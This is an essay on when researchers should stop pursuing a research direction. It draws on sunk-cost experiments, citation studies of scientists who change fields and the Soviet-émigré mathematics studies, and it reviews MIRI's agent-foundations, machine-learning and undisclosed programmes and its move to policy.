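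Researchers mostly invest effort rather than their own money, and effort may matter more when other people are involved. In two preregistered experiments, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found that people persisted more after they had invested effort, after a partner had invested effort, and when they believed the partner could see their decisions. All three conditions apply to a junior researcher who continues a mentor's direction in a field where everyone reads the same forums. However, other experiments have found no difference between public and private decisions, so it is unclear whether visibility on the forums makes researchers persist longer.

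### What helps people stop

Teaching people about sunk costs doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students whose professor had covered sunk costs that semester. About a third chose the $100 trip, the same as among psychology students who had never taken economics. This is weak evidence if the question doesn't measure sunk costs. Ronayne and colleagues found that people's treatment of sunk costs varied with their scores on a test of reflective thinking, but Białek and colleagues found no such relationship for escalation.

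A more popular proposal is to change what people have to answer for, but the finding behind it hasn't held up. In 1992 Simonson and Staw compared several ways of reducing escalation. People who expected to explain how they had reached their decision escalated less, and people who expected to answer for the outcome tended to escalate more. If the finding were reliable, a funder could ask grantees to defend the reasoning behind each decision and not hold a failed project against them. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found no effect in 2021 when they closely followed the original procedure, or when they tried again with more participants and stronger pressure to account for the decision. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt.

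Organisations can also let somebody who didn't choose to start a project decide whether to stop it. Students judging the radar-proof plane as outsiders were less keen to finish it than students who imagined running the company, although 37 of 58 still would have finished it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for it, but none for the other advice they tested, which concerned project failure. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* records a mixed result for a 2022 replication on the same question.

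In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, participants who had inherited the first choice gave a failing division $1.4 million less than those who had made it, but they also gave a successful division $2.5 million less. If a newcomer who takes over a portfolio of research projects behaves this way, good projects will lose support along with weak ones, so using a separate decision-maker may reduce delayed exits but also cause premature ones.

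The most encouraging result comes from Doerflinger et al. (2017), who asked participants to decide in advance to pause and deliberate at a critical point. The plans were implementation intentions, which tie an action to a specific moment, as in "if I reach this point, then I will think it over". In one experiment on escalation and two based on poker, people who had made such plans were less likely to stick with a failing course, even though the plans left them free to continue.

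Experience may not make people neutral about when to stop a project either. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project and having dropped a promising one had different effects on how far managers escalated their commitment to their next project. A research lead who has just abandoned a direction embarrassingly late should therefore be careful about relying on instinct for the next decision.

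### Stopping rules for research

A planned review can still fail if the people in the room are free to explain away whatever they find. In product development, a project with ominous forecasts can survive one review after another and then fail on the market, at much greater expense. A kill criterion reduces this freedom by fixing the condition as well as the date. An interpretability team might write:

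> By 30 September 2027, our method must find the hidden goal in at least six of ten models that another group has trained, and must find more of them than people who see only the models' inputs and outputs. If it doesn't, we stop developing it that day, write up the failures in October and start work on monitoring on 1 November.

An outsider could check whether the team met this condition. It compares the method with the simplest alternative, so the team can't count a result as progress if anyone could have obtained it more easily. It also specifies what people will do next, which makes it harder to treat stopping as the end of their work. A rule such as "Continue while we are making good progress" has none of these features.

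The team should write the criterion before it has invested much. In another version of the plane experiment, students who had already spent the money put the chance of commercial success at 41%, while those starting fresh put it at 34%. Some of that gap may again be reasonable, since the nearly finished plane was the more expensive one, but a team that sets its criterion late will probably be similarly optimistic. Project leaders can also spend early to protect their projects from opponents. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents could challenge the plants. A research lead could get the same protection by hiring quickly or promising tools to other groups.

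How well a criterion works depends on how soon a good direction should meet it. If a working direction has a 10% chance each month of reaching the milestone, as in the earlier example, a deadline of n months stops a fraction 0.9ⁿ of working directions. If the monthly chance is 1%, the fraction is 0.99ⁿ.

| Deadline | Working directions stopped, at 10% a month | Working directions stopped, at 1% a month |
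|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53% | 94% |
| 10 months | 35% | 90% |
| 24 months | 8% | 79% |

Any of these deadlines would stop every hopeless direction, if hopeless directions can't reach the milestone. In the faster case, a 24-month deadline separates good directions from hopeless ones quite well. In the slower case, even a 24-month deadline stops most of the good directions too, so the rule does little more than set an end date. A group in agent foundations that hopes for one major theorem in a decade is closer to the slower case.

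Such a group would need an intermediate test that good directions pass much more often than bad ones. Suppose the group starts with a 40% chance of being on the right track, and after a year outside experts will judge whether its definitions have clarified any problem they already cared about. If good directions pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, a failure lowers the chance from 40% to 14%. If good directions pass 60% of the time and bad ones 50%, a failure lowers it only to 35%. Stopping after the second kind of failure would be close to stopping at random, even if everyone had firmly agreed to the rule. A group that can't find a better test would do well to promise a serious review on a fixed date, which is also closer to what Doerflinger et al. tested.

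Drawing up good criteria takes effort, and the gain may be modest if optimism alone delays an exit. Suppose the team in the earlier example overrates its chance of success by seven percentage points, the gap in the plane experiment. It would leave after fifteen months instead of ten, and lose about as much as the alternative yields in one month. This is only an illustration, since it applies students' guesses about an aircraft to an invented research project. Still, biases of this size explain delays of months more easily than delays of years. The participants in these experiments also had very little to lose by leaving, because they could move their money to the other division at once, without learning a new subject or giving up a reputation in the old one.

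## What publication records show about scientists who change subject

Unlike the participants in those experiments, scientists who change subject have to learn a new literature, find new colleagues and win over readers who have never heard of them. Publication records show roughly how difficult this is, and they cover millions of decisions by people with careers at stake. But scientists choose whether to move, so those who move may differ from those who stay in ways that also affect their later work. The most useful studies look at moves set off by events the scientists didn't choose, such as a retraction or the fall of the Soviet Union.

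### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents from 1970 to 2015. They wanted to know what happens to people's work as they move further from what they did before. To measure the distance, they count how often an author's papers of the previous three years cited each journal, do the same for the new paper, and compare the two lists:

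pivot size = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the list of counts for the earlier papers and b is the list for the new paper. The dot means multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in a.

Suppose a theorist's recent papers cited a logic journal 40 times and a decision theory journal 30 times. The new paper cites the logic journal 3 times and a machine-learning journal 4 times. Only the logic journal is on both lists, so a · b is 40 × 3 = 120. The lengths |a| and |b| are 50 and 5, so the pivot size is 1 − 120 ÷ 250, or 0.52. A paper that cited only the two old journals, in the same proportions as before, would score 0, and one that cited neither would score 1. If a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' scores.

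The further authors moved, the fewer citations their papers received. Papers with the smallest pivots got about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and papers with the largest got about 55% fewer. The average paper ranked at the 58th percentile for the smallest pivots and the 36th for the largest. The same researcher's papers also received fewer citations when the move was larger, so the pattern isn't just due to weaker researchers moving more.

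Hill and colleagues mainly count "hits", papers in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, and find that large pivots produce fewer of them. The gap is even wider for the top 1% and the top 0.1%. The records therefore don't support a common argument for large moves, that outsiders fail more but occasionally produce the breakthrough.

These figures also leave out work that never reached a journal. Of the 1.07 million preprints posted between 2015 and 2018, nearly all with the smallest pivots became published articles, but only about two thirds with the largest pivots did. Counting unpublished preprints as failures lowers the estimated chance of a hit from a very large pivot by about a third.

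The penalty has grown over the past five decades. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that it holds across fields, career stages and levels of productivity.

The cause of the penalty matters a good deal to a field that cares more about results than credit. Newcomers to a subject may be unknown there, or their usual readers may not follow them, so good work goes unread. Or they may know less about the subject, which would make their work worse.

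Some of the evidence suggests that scientists do worse work when they change subject. Economists have estimated the value of listed companies' patents from how share prices move when the patents are granted. Patents further from the inventors' earlier work are worth less on this measure, and investors have little reason to care about an inventor's standing among academics. Other inventors' patents are also less likely to cite scientific papers that are far from the researchers' earlier work.

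*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that even PhD applicants, who have almost no reputation to lose, are at a disadvantage in admissions when they apply to a different discipline. The disadvantage shrinks by roughly three quarters if one of their recommenders publishes in the new discipline, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. This suggests that admissions committees distrust switchers. Their doubts may have had some basis, because the switchers who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work later.

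### Researchers who had a reason to move

Perhaps people make large moves when their old work is going badly, and would have been cited less wherever they went. To address this possibility, Hill and colleagues studied researchers who had relied on a paper that was later retracted. They started from 13,455 retractions and excluded anyone who had written one of the retracted papers, since a retraction might hurt those people in other ways. The remaining group was 164,988 people who had cited one of these papers before its retraction, including 18,505 who had cited it at least twice. Hill and colleagues compared this group with 162,793 similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

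After the retraction, people who had relied on the paper moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group did, and the impact of their papers fell. The same comparison for psychology covers a much smaller group, 843 authors who had repeatedly cited findings that failed to replicate in 2015.

Moving may not explain all of the fall in impact, because a retraction can also make the whole line of work look doubtful, including papers by people who stay in it. Some of those who moved might have lost as many citations by staying. For a researcher whose direction has just had a bad result, the relevant comparison is between moving and staying in that damaged direction, but the retraction study compares those who moved with people whose direction was fine.

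COVID-19 drew scientists into a new subject, and they published about 95,500 papers on it in 2020. To measure how far they had moved from their earlier work, Hill and colleagues took 6,406 scientists who had first published in 2005 and wrote about COVID-19 in 2020. They matched each one to a scientist in the same field with a similar output who hadn't written about COVID-19. The scientists who wrote about it had moved unusually far. Their papers were too new to have built up citations, so Hill and colleagues judged papers by how often their journals had published highly cited work.

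The penalty appeared in COVID-19 research too, even though almost everyone wanted that research. Strong demand and plenty of money evidently don't turn an outsider into an expert within a year, which matters for anyone who hopes to move many researchers into alignment quickly. But the study doesn't show that the newcomers should have stayed away. A virologist's paper on COVID-19 may well have been better than an economist's, but the economist's paper may still have been more useful than what the economist would otherwise have written that year.

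### Whether citations measure the right thing

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, asked one evaluator to assess an earlier version of the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarize the evaluation in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The evaluator praises the data but worries about the use of journals rather than fields to measure distance, the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and benefits of pivoting that the study doesn't explore.

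The published version answers the worry about journals fairly well. Hill and colleagues measured distance again using 154 broad fields instead of 40,225 journals, and the penalty remained. They also found much the same pattern when they counted citations over two, five and ten years, so the penalty can't be fully explained by unfamiliar papers taking longer to get cited.

The rewards of a move might still come later, in the fifth or tenth paper on the new subject. The main measure compares each paper with the author's previous three years of work, so after three years in a new subject, a researcher's next paper on it counts as a small pivot. The study therefore mostly captures the difficulty of entering a new subject. Hill and colleagues still found the penalty when they compared papers with authors' whole careers, but that comparison doesn't separate out the researchers who had settled into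 their new subject.

If journals have come to prefer specialised work, as the evaluator suggests, some of the growth in the penalty comes from editors' preferences. That part should matter less to alignment researchers than to most scientists, since much of what they write is never submitted to a journal.

Citations can also mislead as a guide for alignment because someone who leaves a direction with a hundred researchers for one with ten has far fewer people to cite them, even if the new work is more useful. Comparing papers within fields doesn't correct for this, because the 154 fields are too broad to separate one alignment direction from another. The distance measure treats a preprint server as a single venue, so an agent foundations paper and an interpretability paper that mostly cite preprints could look closer than they are.

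So the penalty probably overstates how much usefulness a researcher loses by changing subject. But fashion is unlikely to explain all of it, because investors and inventors also place less value on work that is further from a researcher's earlier subjects.

Suppose, pessimistically, that a researcher who moves produces 35% of their normal output for three years, which is the citation gap between the largest and smallest pivots, and then recovers fully. With ten years left, they would do 3 × 0.35 + 7 = 8.05 years' worth of work in the new direction, compared with 10 in the old one. By this rough estimate, the new direction needs to be worth at least 1.24 times as much per year for the move to break even. With five years left it needs to be worth 1.64 times as much, and with three years left nearly three times as much.

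The jump between five years and three is large because the penalty applies to all of the researcher's work in the three-year case. In reality the penalty should fade as the researcher learns, and most moves between alignment directions are smaller than this one, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

For most of the Soviet period, Soviet mathematicians worked apart from the West. The authorities opened letters they sent abroad, and they needed permission to publish outside the country. As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different fields. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) reports that in the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics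 for every American one.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. Few people had expected this, and American mathematicians had chosen their specialities years earlier without considering Soviet competition. As a result, some had brilliant new rivals while others barely noticed the change.

American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive. They wrote fewer outstanding papers, and the weaker among them were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. Students of the Soviet émigrés did well, but students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style topics lost more than those students gained. In total, the émigrés' papers roughly made up for the papers that Americans no longer wrote.

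In a second study, *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran asked who had changed field and how long it took them. They used 711,497 papers by 78,684 American mathematicians, sorted into 73 fields, and called the ten fields with the most Soviet papers "Soviet-style". They took each mathematician's first paper as a sign of the field that person had trained in.

Before the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians trained in Soviet-style fields wrote 30–35% of their later papers outside those fields, and by 2005 they wrote about 50% outside them. Mathematicians trained in other fields hardly changed. Mathematicians evidently leave a direction when conditions in it get worse, but the shift only became clear about five years after the émigrés arrived.

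The move took time. The table shows the average number of years between one paper and the next.

| Kind of move | Before 1992 | After 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in Soviet-style fields | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Staying in other fields | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| First paper ever outside Soviet-style fields, by people trained in them | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| First paper ever in Soviet-style fields, by people trained elsewhere | 2.2 | 3.4 |

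Retraining accounted for only part of the five years without a paper. Borjas and Doran also compared each mathematician's gaps between papers with that person's usual gap. For people trained in Soviet-style fields, a first paper outside those fields took about nine months longer than usual before 1992 and a little over two years longer afterwards.

Even these figures may not measure what it takes to learn a new field. Some mathematicians may have moved because competition had already stopped them producing papers, in which case the delay caused the move. Borjas and Doran say they can't separate the two explanations with their data. They also think congestion may have played a part, since many people were leaving the same narrow areas for others at the same time. Similar congestion could occur if a popular alignment direction collapsed and everyone in it applied to join the same alternative.

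The team in the earlier worked example lost 20 units by retraining, equal to ten months of output in the new direction. That number was invented, but it is close to the nine months that mathematicians needed in normal times. If retraining took as long as it did after 1992, moving would be worthwhile only if the team had nearly three years left before the deadline, instead of nineteen months.

The mathematicians who left were mostly younger and less productive. The most prolific 1% or so didn't leave at all. Tenure reduced the effect of the Soviet arrival on a mathematician's chance of moving by 3.5 percentage points on one of the study's two measures, but made no clear difference on the other.

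Borjas and Doran conclude that the most prolific mathematicians stayed in their fields because they had the most to gain from working near the newcomers. Although they had the most invested in their old skills, moving was easier for them than for others, since they took less time to produce a first paper in a new field. Senior people who stay in a direction that others are leaving therefore aren't necessarily stuck, and may be among the few who still benefit from it.

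New mathematicians adjusted more smoothly because they had nothing to unlearn. The share whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field fell from about 33% in 1989 to 22% in 2007. This was a substantial change that nobody ordered, but it took 18 years, which is another reason to doubt that newcomers alone can redirect a field that has only five years to change.

These mathematicians left because others were better at their subject and jobs and journal pages were limited, not because their direction had failed. If anything, it was flourishing. Alignment currently has more money and projects than people, so the same influx might have been welcome there. The evidence that carries over to alignment is mainly about how long it takes to change subject.

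### Specialists in fast and slow fields

Skill lock-in depends on both how much an expert gains by staying and how much they lose by leaving. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) uses the same event to study this. Soviet results had been largely unknown abroad, so their release made some parts of theoretical mathematics suddenly move much faster than others.

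Contact with Soviet mathematicians could bring large gains. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor told him that colleagues in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They classed mathematicians as specialists if all their papers before the Soviet collapse were in one of 33 subfields, and as generalists if they were in the most diversified tenth. Someone who split their papers evenly between two subfields would roughly meet the generalist threshold, so generalists had not necessarily worked in many subfields. The study also matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar records before the collapse.

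Specialists gained on generalists in the subfields that sped up, while generalists did better in slower ones. The proposed explanation is that a specialist in a slow field has a fixed set of ideas to combine and eventually runs out of good combinations, while a generalist can bring in ideas from elsewhere. When new results arrive quickly, a generalist can't keep up with several fields at once, but a specialist knows enough to use the results immediately. Potential collaborators seem to have noticed, because they sought out specialists in fast fields and generalists in slow ones.

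This is compatible with the finding that Americans in Soviet-style fields became less productive, because a specialist can do worse than before and still do better than a generalist in the same field. The samples also differ. The Americans Borjas and Doran studied competed with the émigrés for jobs, whereas many of the mathematicians in the other study lived in countries that received few émigrés.

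The study leaves out researchers between the two extremes, who are presumably the majority. Its fast fields also sped up because decades of finished work arrived at once, which differs from a field speeding up because more people join. Still, the study suggests that specialising is a worse choice in a direction that has slowed down, and that a researcher there would benefit from learning a second subject before deciding whether to leave the first.

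Specialists may also stop seeing alternatives. Teodoridis and colleagues describe a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins gave people five water-measuring problems with the same laborious solution, then problems that the old method could solve but that also had a much simpler solution. Among people who had worked through the whole first set, more than 60% found the simpler solution if Luchins had warned them to be careful, and none did otherwise. A few minutes of practice is very different from a career, but the effect has held up in later studies. It's encouraging that a warning helped so much, since teaching people about sunk costs apparently doesn't.

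### What happens to a field when its leader is gone

A direction can also persist because outsiders stay away. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), which follows the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared each speciality with similar ones whose leading figures were still alive.

After the star died, the star's collaborators published less in the speciality, while everyone else published about 8% more on average. The extra papers drew on different earlier literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They came mainly from outsiders, who had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. Fewer outsiders entered specialities where the star's former collaborators still controlled funding or journals.

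This shows that a prominent scientist can keep a speciality from changing direction without persuading anyone, because people with other ideas go elsewhere. It isn't evidence that those 452 scientists should have left sooner, since each could have been working as well as ever. Many alignment directions are small and closely tied to one or two founders. An outsider who thinks such a direction needs a different approach may start something else under a new name, leaving the original direction unchallenged.

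People who depend on a leader also lose more when the leader leaves. Borjas and Doran cite two studies by Fabian Waldinger of scientists who left Germany under the Nazis. The departures harmed the doctoral students left behind but not the scientists' established colleagues. A research lead who leaves a direction should probably worry more about junior researchers than about peers.

### How strongly skills hold theorists in place

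These studies give some reason to expect skill lock-in among theorists. A theorist who takes up experimental machine learning cites almost entirely new sources, so the move would be close to the maximum pivot size. Theory also tends to progress slowly, and the mathematics evidence suggests that specialists gradually lose their advantage where progress is slow. Staying can then become less rewarding for the theorist while leaving gets no easier. Tenure, or a long-term grant for the old topic, may further weaken the incentive to leave.

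The argument against this is that mathematical training seems to transfer quite well, at least within mathematics. Borjas and Doran used citations between the 73 fields to measure how far apart they are, and found a median distance of 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Mathematicians who moved between groups of fields were often entering a literature that had almost nothing to do with their own. Before 1992, the move delayed them by about nine months, which is a short time for someone with a whole career ahead of them.

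The mathematicians in these studies who changed subject were still proving theorems afterwards. Someone who moves from proving theorems to training neural networks has to write code, run experiments and judge messy results, and experience with proofs may not help much with those. The studies' records contain only mathematics papers, so a mathematician who left for experimental work in another discipline and thrived there would look like one who stopped publishing.

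Alignment theorists, including those at MIRI, could probably move from one theory programme to another in less than a year. The closest evidence, from PhD students who switch discipline, suggests that moving to experimental work could take much longer. Working with someone who already knows the new area could shorten the move, but only up to a point, because Hill and colleagues find that the pivot penalty persists across different kinds of collaboration.

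### Whether AI tools make it easier to move

AI could change these estimates, because a model that can explain a literature and write code for experiments reduces how much a newcomer has to learn. The evidence so far points towards narrower choices of subject. In a *Nature* study published in January 2026, James Evans and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41 million papers involved AI. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, scientists who wrote these papers published more than three times as many articles as other scientists and advanced faster in their careers. But AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

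Ambitious and productive people may take up AI sooner, so the difference in output can't all be attributed to the tools. A fairly simple possible explanation for the finding about subjects is that established fields have the data and standard problems that AI tools need. A researcher who gets three times as much done by staying in such a field has a new reason not to leave it.

The study covers papers written before late 2026, so it provides little evidence about the AI agents of that time. It also doesn't follow individual scientists through a change of subject, which is the information needed here. In the worked example, an AI system that made people twice as productive in both directions would not change the decision. A system that cut the ten months of retraining to three would favour moving, while one that mainly sped up work people already knew how to do would favour staying.

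## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other theory programmes

MIRI has left the longest public record of alignment theorists deciding whether to continue their research. Its leaders published their plans, forecasts and second thoughts for more than a decade. By mid-2024 they had dropped two newer research programmes and parted with the team working on the oldest.

The organisation had changed course before. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) says that he examined this assumption, decided by reasoning alone that it was wrong, and turned the organisation towards alignment around 2003. MIRI then spent some years building a community of people interested in AI risk, and made agent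 foundations its main work in 2013.

### The agent foundations agenda

Nate Soares, who led MIRI for most of the period covered here, called the aim of this work "deconfusion". Soares (2018), *2018 update*, compares it to the history of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 got confused when they asked what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn concepts that remove the confusion. Soares thought people were still similarly confused when they applied words such as "optimisation" to AI. He expected the theory to let engineers state the problem properly, not to give them a way to build a safe system.

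Much of the agenda concerned agents that are part of the world they reason about. A chess program is separate from the board it reasons about, but an AI system acting in the real world is smaller than the world it has to model. It may need to reason about its own program, and some of its parts may work against others.

One of the technical problems was logical uncertainty. In standard probability theory, a reasoner who is certain of some axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of π. No real system can work out all these consequences, so one that reasons about its own program, or about a successor it might build, needs sensible degrees of belief about mathematical facts it hasn't worked out yet.

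In 2016 MIRI presented logical induction, a way to assign reasonable probabilities to conjectures before anyone proves or refutes them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, if the market kept selling shares in "this digit of π is a 7" for 5 cents each, for one distant digit after another, a trader who kept buying would earn an average of 5 cents a share forever, because about a tenth of the digits will be 7s. So the price of these shares has to settle at about 10 cents, unless the digits contain a pattern that a fast program could find.

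The researchers also gave a procedure for producing such prices, but it is far too slow to use. Soares described the result as a clue to why it makes sense to say "probably" in mathematics, not as a full explanation.

MIRI scored its own progress each year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), based on the largest result in each area. The scores below come from MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) and *2017 in review* (2018).

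| Problem area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 | Result for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and modelling the world from inside it | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a successor or another agent | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Tolerating errors in an AI system's design | 1 | 1 | 1 | no separate score |
| Specifying what the system should value | 1 | 2 | 1 | no separate score |

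Agent foundations scored well on these measures, and once far exceeded Soares's forecast. But the scores measured the size of theorems, and a programme can produce large theorems without bringing anyone closer to an aligned system. Lakatos made a similar complaint about Carnap. The two areas with the lowest scores were also the closest to the practical problem. The original agenda, as quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, called it vital to find a way for agents to learn what to value.

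### The machine-learning agenda

In 2016 MIRI began a second agenda, on systems built with machine learning, and assigned half of its team to it. A paper by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch set out eight lines of research (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). One was to train systems to notice and alert people when their training data didn't settle the right answer.

This programme was the quickest to end. MIRI classed most of it under error tolerance and value specification. For 2016, MIRI had forecast a score of 3 in both areas, but scored 1 and 2 respectively. By March 2017, eight months after the paper, Soares expected only a 1 in each. That year, the programme's researchers left on good terms for other projects, and MIRI reduced its work on the agenda. MIRI's explanation, published in November 2018, was that the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its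 other agendas.

The order of events isn't clear, so this may not have been the prompt response to evidence that it sounds like. The agenda may have shrunk because it was going badly, or it may have looked less tractable because the people who could do the work had left.

It is also possible that most of MIRI never turned to machine learning. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), an outside assessment for donors, considered the turn a mistake, but then found that most of what MIRI had published was still agent foundations. An organisation of theorists can announce a pivot and keep doing theory, which is one form skill lock-in could take.

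### The undisclosed directions

A third programme started in 2017 and soon became MIRI's largest. Benya Fallenstein had begun an earlier version around 2015. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and the resulting networks are very hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation for powerful AI that people could understand from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

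MIRI kept nearly all of this private, mainly because it feared that the results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. It promised that in the autumn of 2017 it would reassess how much to put into the programme, "based on how projects are progressing". This was far from a kill criterion, because it set no condition for ending the programme. In December 2017 MIRI (2017) announced that it would hire about ten more researchers over two years, mostly software engineers.

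MIRI remained highly confident for another year. Soares wrote in November 2018 that "none of us expect this research to die soon". He also admitted that outsiders would see little practical value in it and that MIRI had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments.

The first public sign of trouble was MIRI's *2018 in review* (May 2019), which describes progress as steady but "significantly slower than we'd like" and attributes this partly to the usual difficulties of developing software. In MIRI's *2019 Fundraiser* (December 2019), Soares said he was disappointed and had expected more exciting results by then. MIRI had just doubled its team to about 20, yet it still planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

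A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because they thought the research was moving too slowly to meet the deadline.

The published doubts preceded the exit by 19 months, or by 12 counting from Soares's disappointment. Private doubts may have begun earlier. The delay is no longer than one would expect from a slightly overoptimistic team. The plan to keep hiring isn't clear evidence of escalation, since MIRI had made growth its priority before the doubts appeared.

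MIRI's way of judging progress in between was weaker. In 2019 Soares's main evidence was that he felt less confused each week. He would recognise, for example, that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. A researcher could feel this way in a sound programme, but also in a hopeless one that had created its own confusions. Soares added that years could pass between sizeable results in such research. If so, he could learn little about whether the programme was working from another year without such a result, or from feeling less confused.

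Whether MIRI stayed too long also depends on whether its people had something better to do. MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about nearly every other approach to alignment, so by their own judgment they weren't late. The engineers they had hired might disagree, since some had come from Google and OpenAI and had other options. One new colleague was due to start in February 2020, ten months before the verdict, and MIRI spent about $7.7 million that year.

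Soares couldn't say whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. Each explanation would have very different implications for anyone who wanted to try again. Outsiders couldn't help settle the question because they hadn't seen the work. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that some donors had complained that they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to donate. Secrecy may have been sensible while the programme still had a chance of succeeding, but because of it the rest of the field learned almost nothing when the programme failed.

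### The turn to policy and the end of the theory team

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It continued some support for agent foundations and for people who wanted to rescue the 2017 projects, and it wrote up its views at length. By late 2021 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

In 2023 MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication, and in January 2024 it explained why. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made them more doubtful that technical work would finish in time. The public had also been more receptive than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and senators invited MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to a forum on AI. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human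 AI.

The second reason was that an alternative MIRI had long written off had improved, which had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's theorems. MIRI still rated the alternative's chances as very poor, but better than those of the other plans it knew of. In the bandit models, the decision is also supposed to depend on how the options compare.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in the same document. She accepted a short push on policy, but thought that MIRI was best at research in the longer run, and that officials and AI companies lacked solid technical arguments more than public appeals.

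MIRI promised in its January update to continue alignment research. But in June it announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had become steadily more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it within MIRI's legal structure as an independent group with its own funds, but decided against both.

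The agenda had lasted eleven years, and two and a half years had passed since Yudkowsky's bleak assessment in 2021. When MIRI let the team go, it praised their output but judged the work too slow for the time left, rather than wrong.

A reader objected that this made little sense for an organisation that wanted to halt AI development, since a halt is meant to gain time for such work. Someone from MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. That is a stronger judgement than "too slow", and MIRI hasn't explained it in the same detail. Another reader asked for a post-mortem.

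### Who moved and who stayed

MIRI's history offers some direct evidence of skill lock-in, although it involves a few dozen people at most. When the 2017 programme ended, MIRI said some staff were leaving because it was moving away from work "they were particularly suited for". Others tried to rescue the old projects, and a third group began new experiments. The first two groups stayed close to what they already knew.

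People with engineering backgrounds seem to have moved most easily. Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, for example, did not have to abandon years of specialised mathematics. Shlegeris, who ran much of MIRI's recruitment of programmers, went on to lead Redwood Research, which experiments on real AI systems. Hubinger, a software engineer who joined MIRI in 2019 with his own ideas about how trained systems acquire goals, later went to Anthropic.

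The theorists stayed in theory, where changing direction can be easy. Around December 2018, Abram Demski lost confidence in treating learning and decision-making as separate problems, and within a year he was spending more of his time on an approach based on learning theory. This fits the earlier estimate that theorists can switch between theory programmes in less than a year.

Losing his place at MIRI harmed him more than changing his mind did. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he reported that he had been out of work for over a month. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to discussions about the team's future, and later to grant applications and job hunting. He hadn't secured any funding, so he asked readers to support him directly. He was continuing the same research, so none of this time went into learning a new subject.

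Most of the theorists still believed in the work, so they may not have been trapped. Someone who thinks agent foundations is the most important research available will stay in it whether or not they could retrain, so outsiders can't tell from who stays whether people believe in the work or are unable to leave.

One person who had been trying to find the team a home at first thought MIRI was making a bad mistake. After talking to the team he changed his mind, because he thought the team would do better in an organisation that believed in its work and let it raise its own money. By then the team had no agreed leader or agenda, and the likely solution was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

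When MIRI pivoted to policy and outreach, a reader of its January update wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge could make the switch. Most of them didn't have to because, according to MIRI (2024), the organisation spent that year hiring and training new people for communications and governance. An organisation can replace its staff, so it can leave a research direction much faster than the people who specialised in it.

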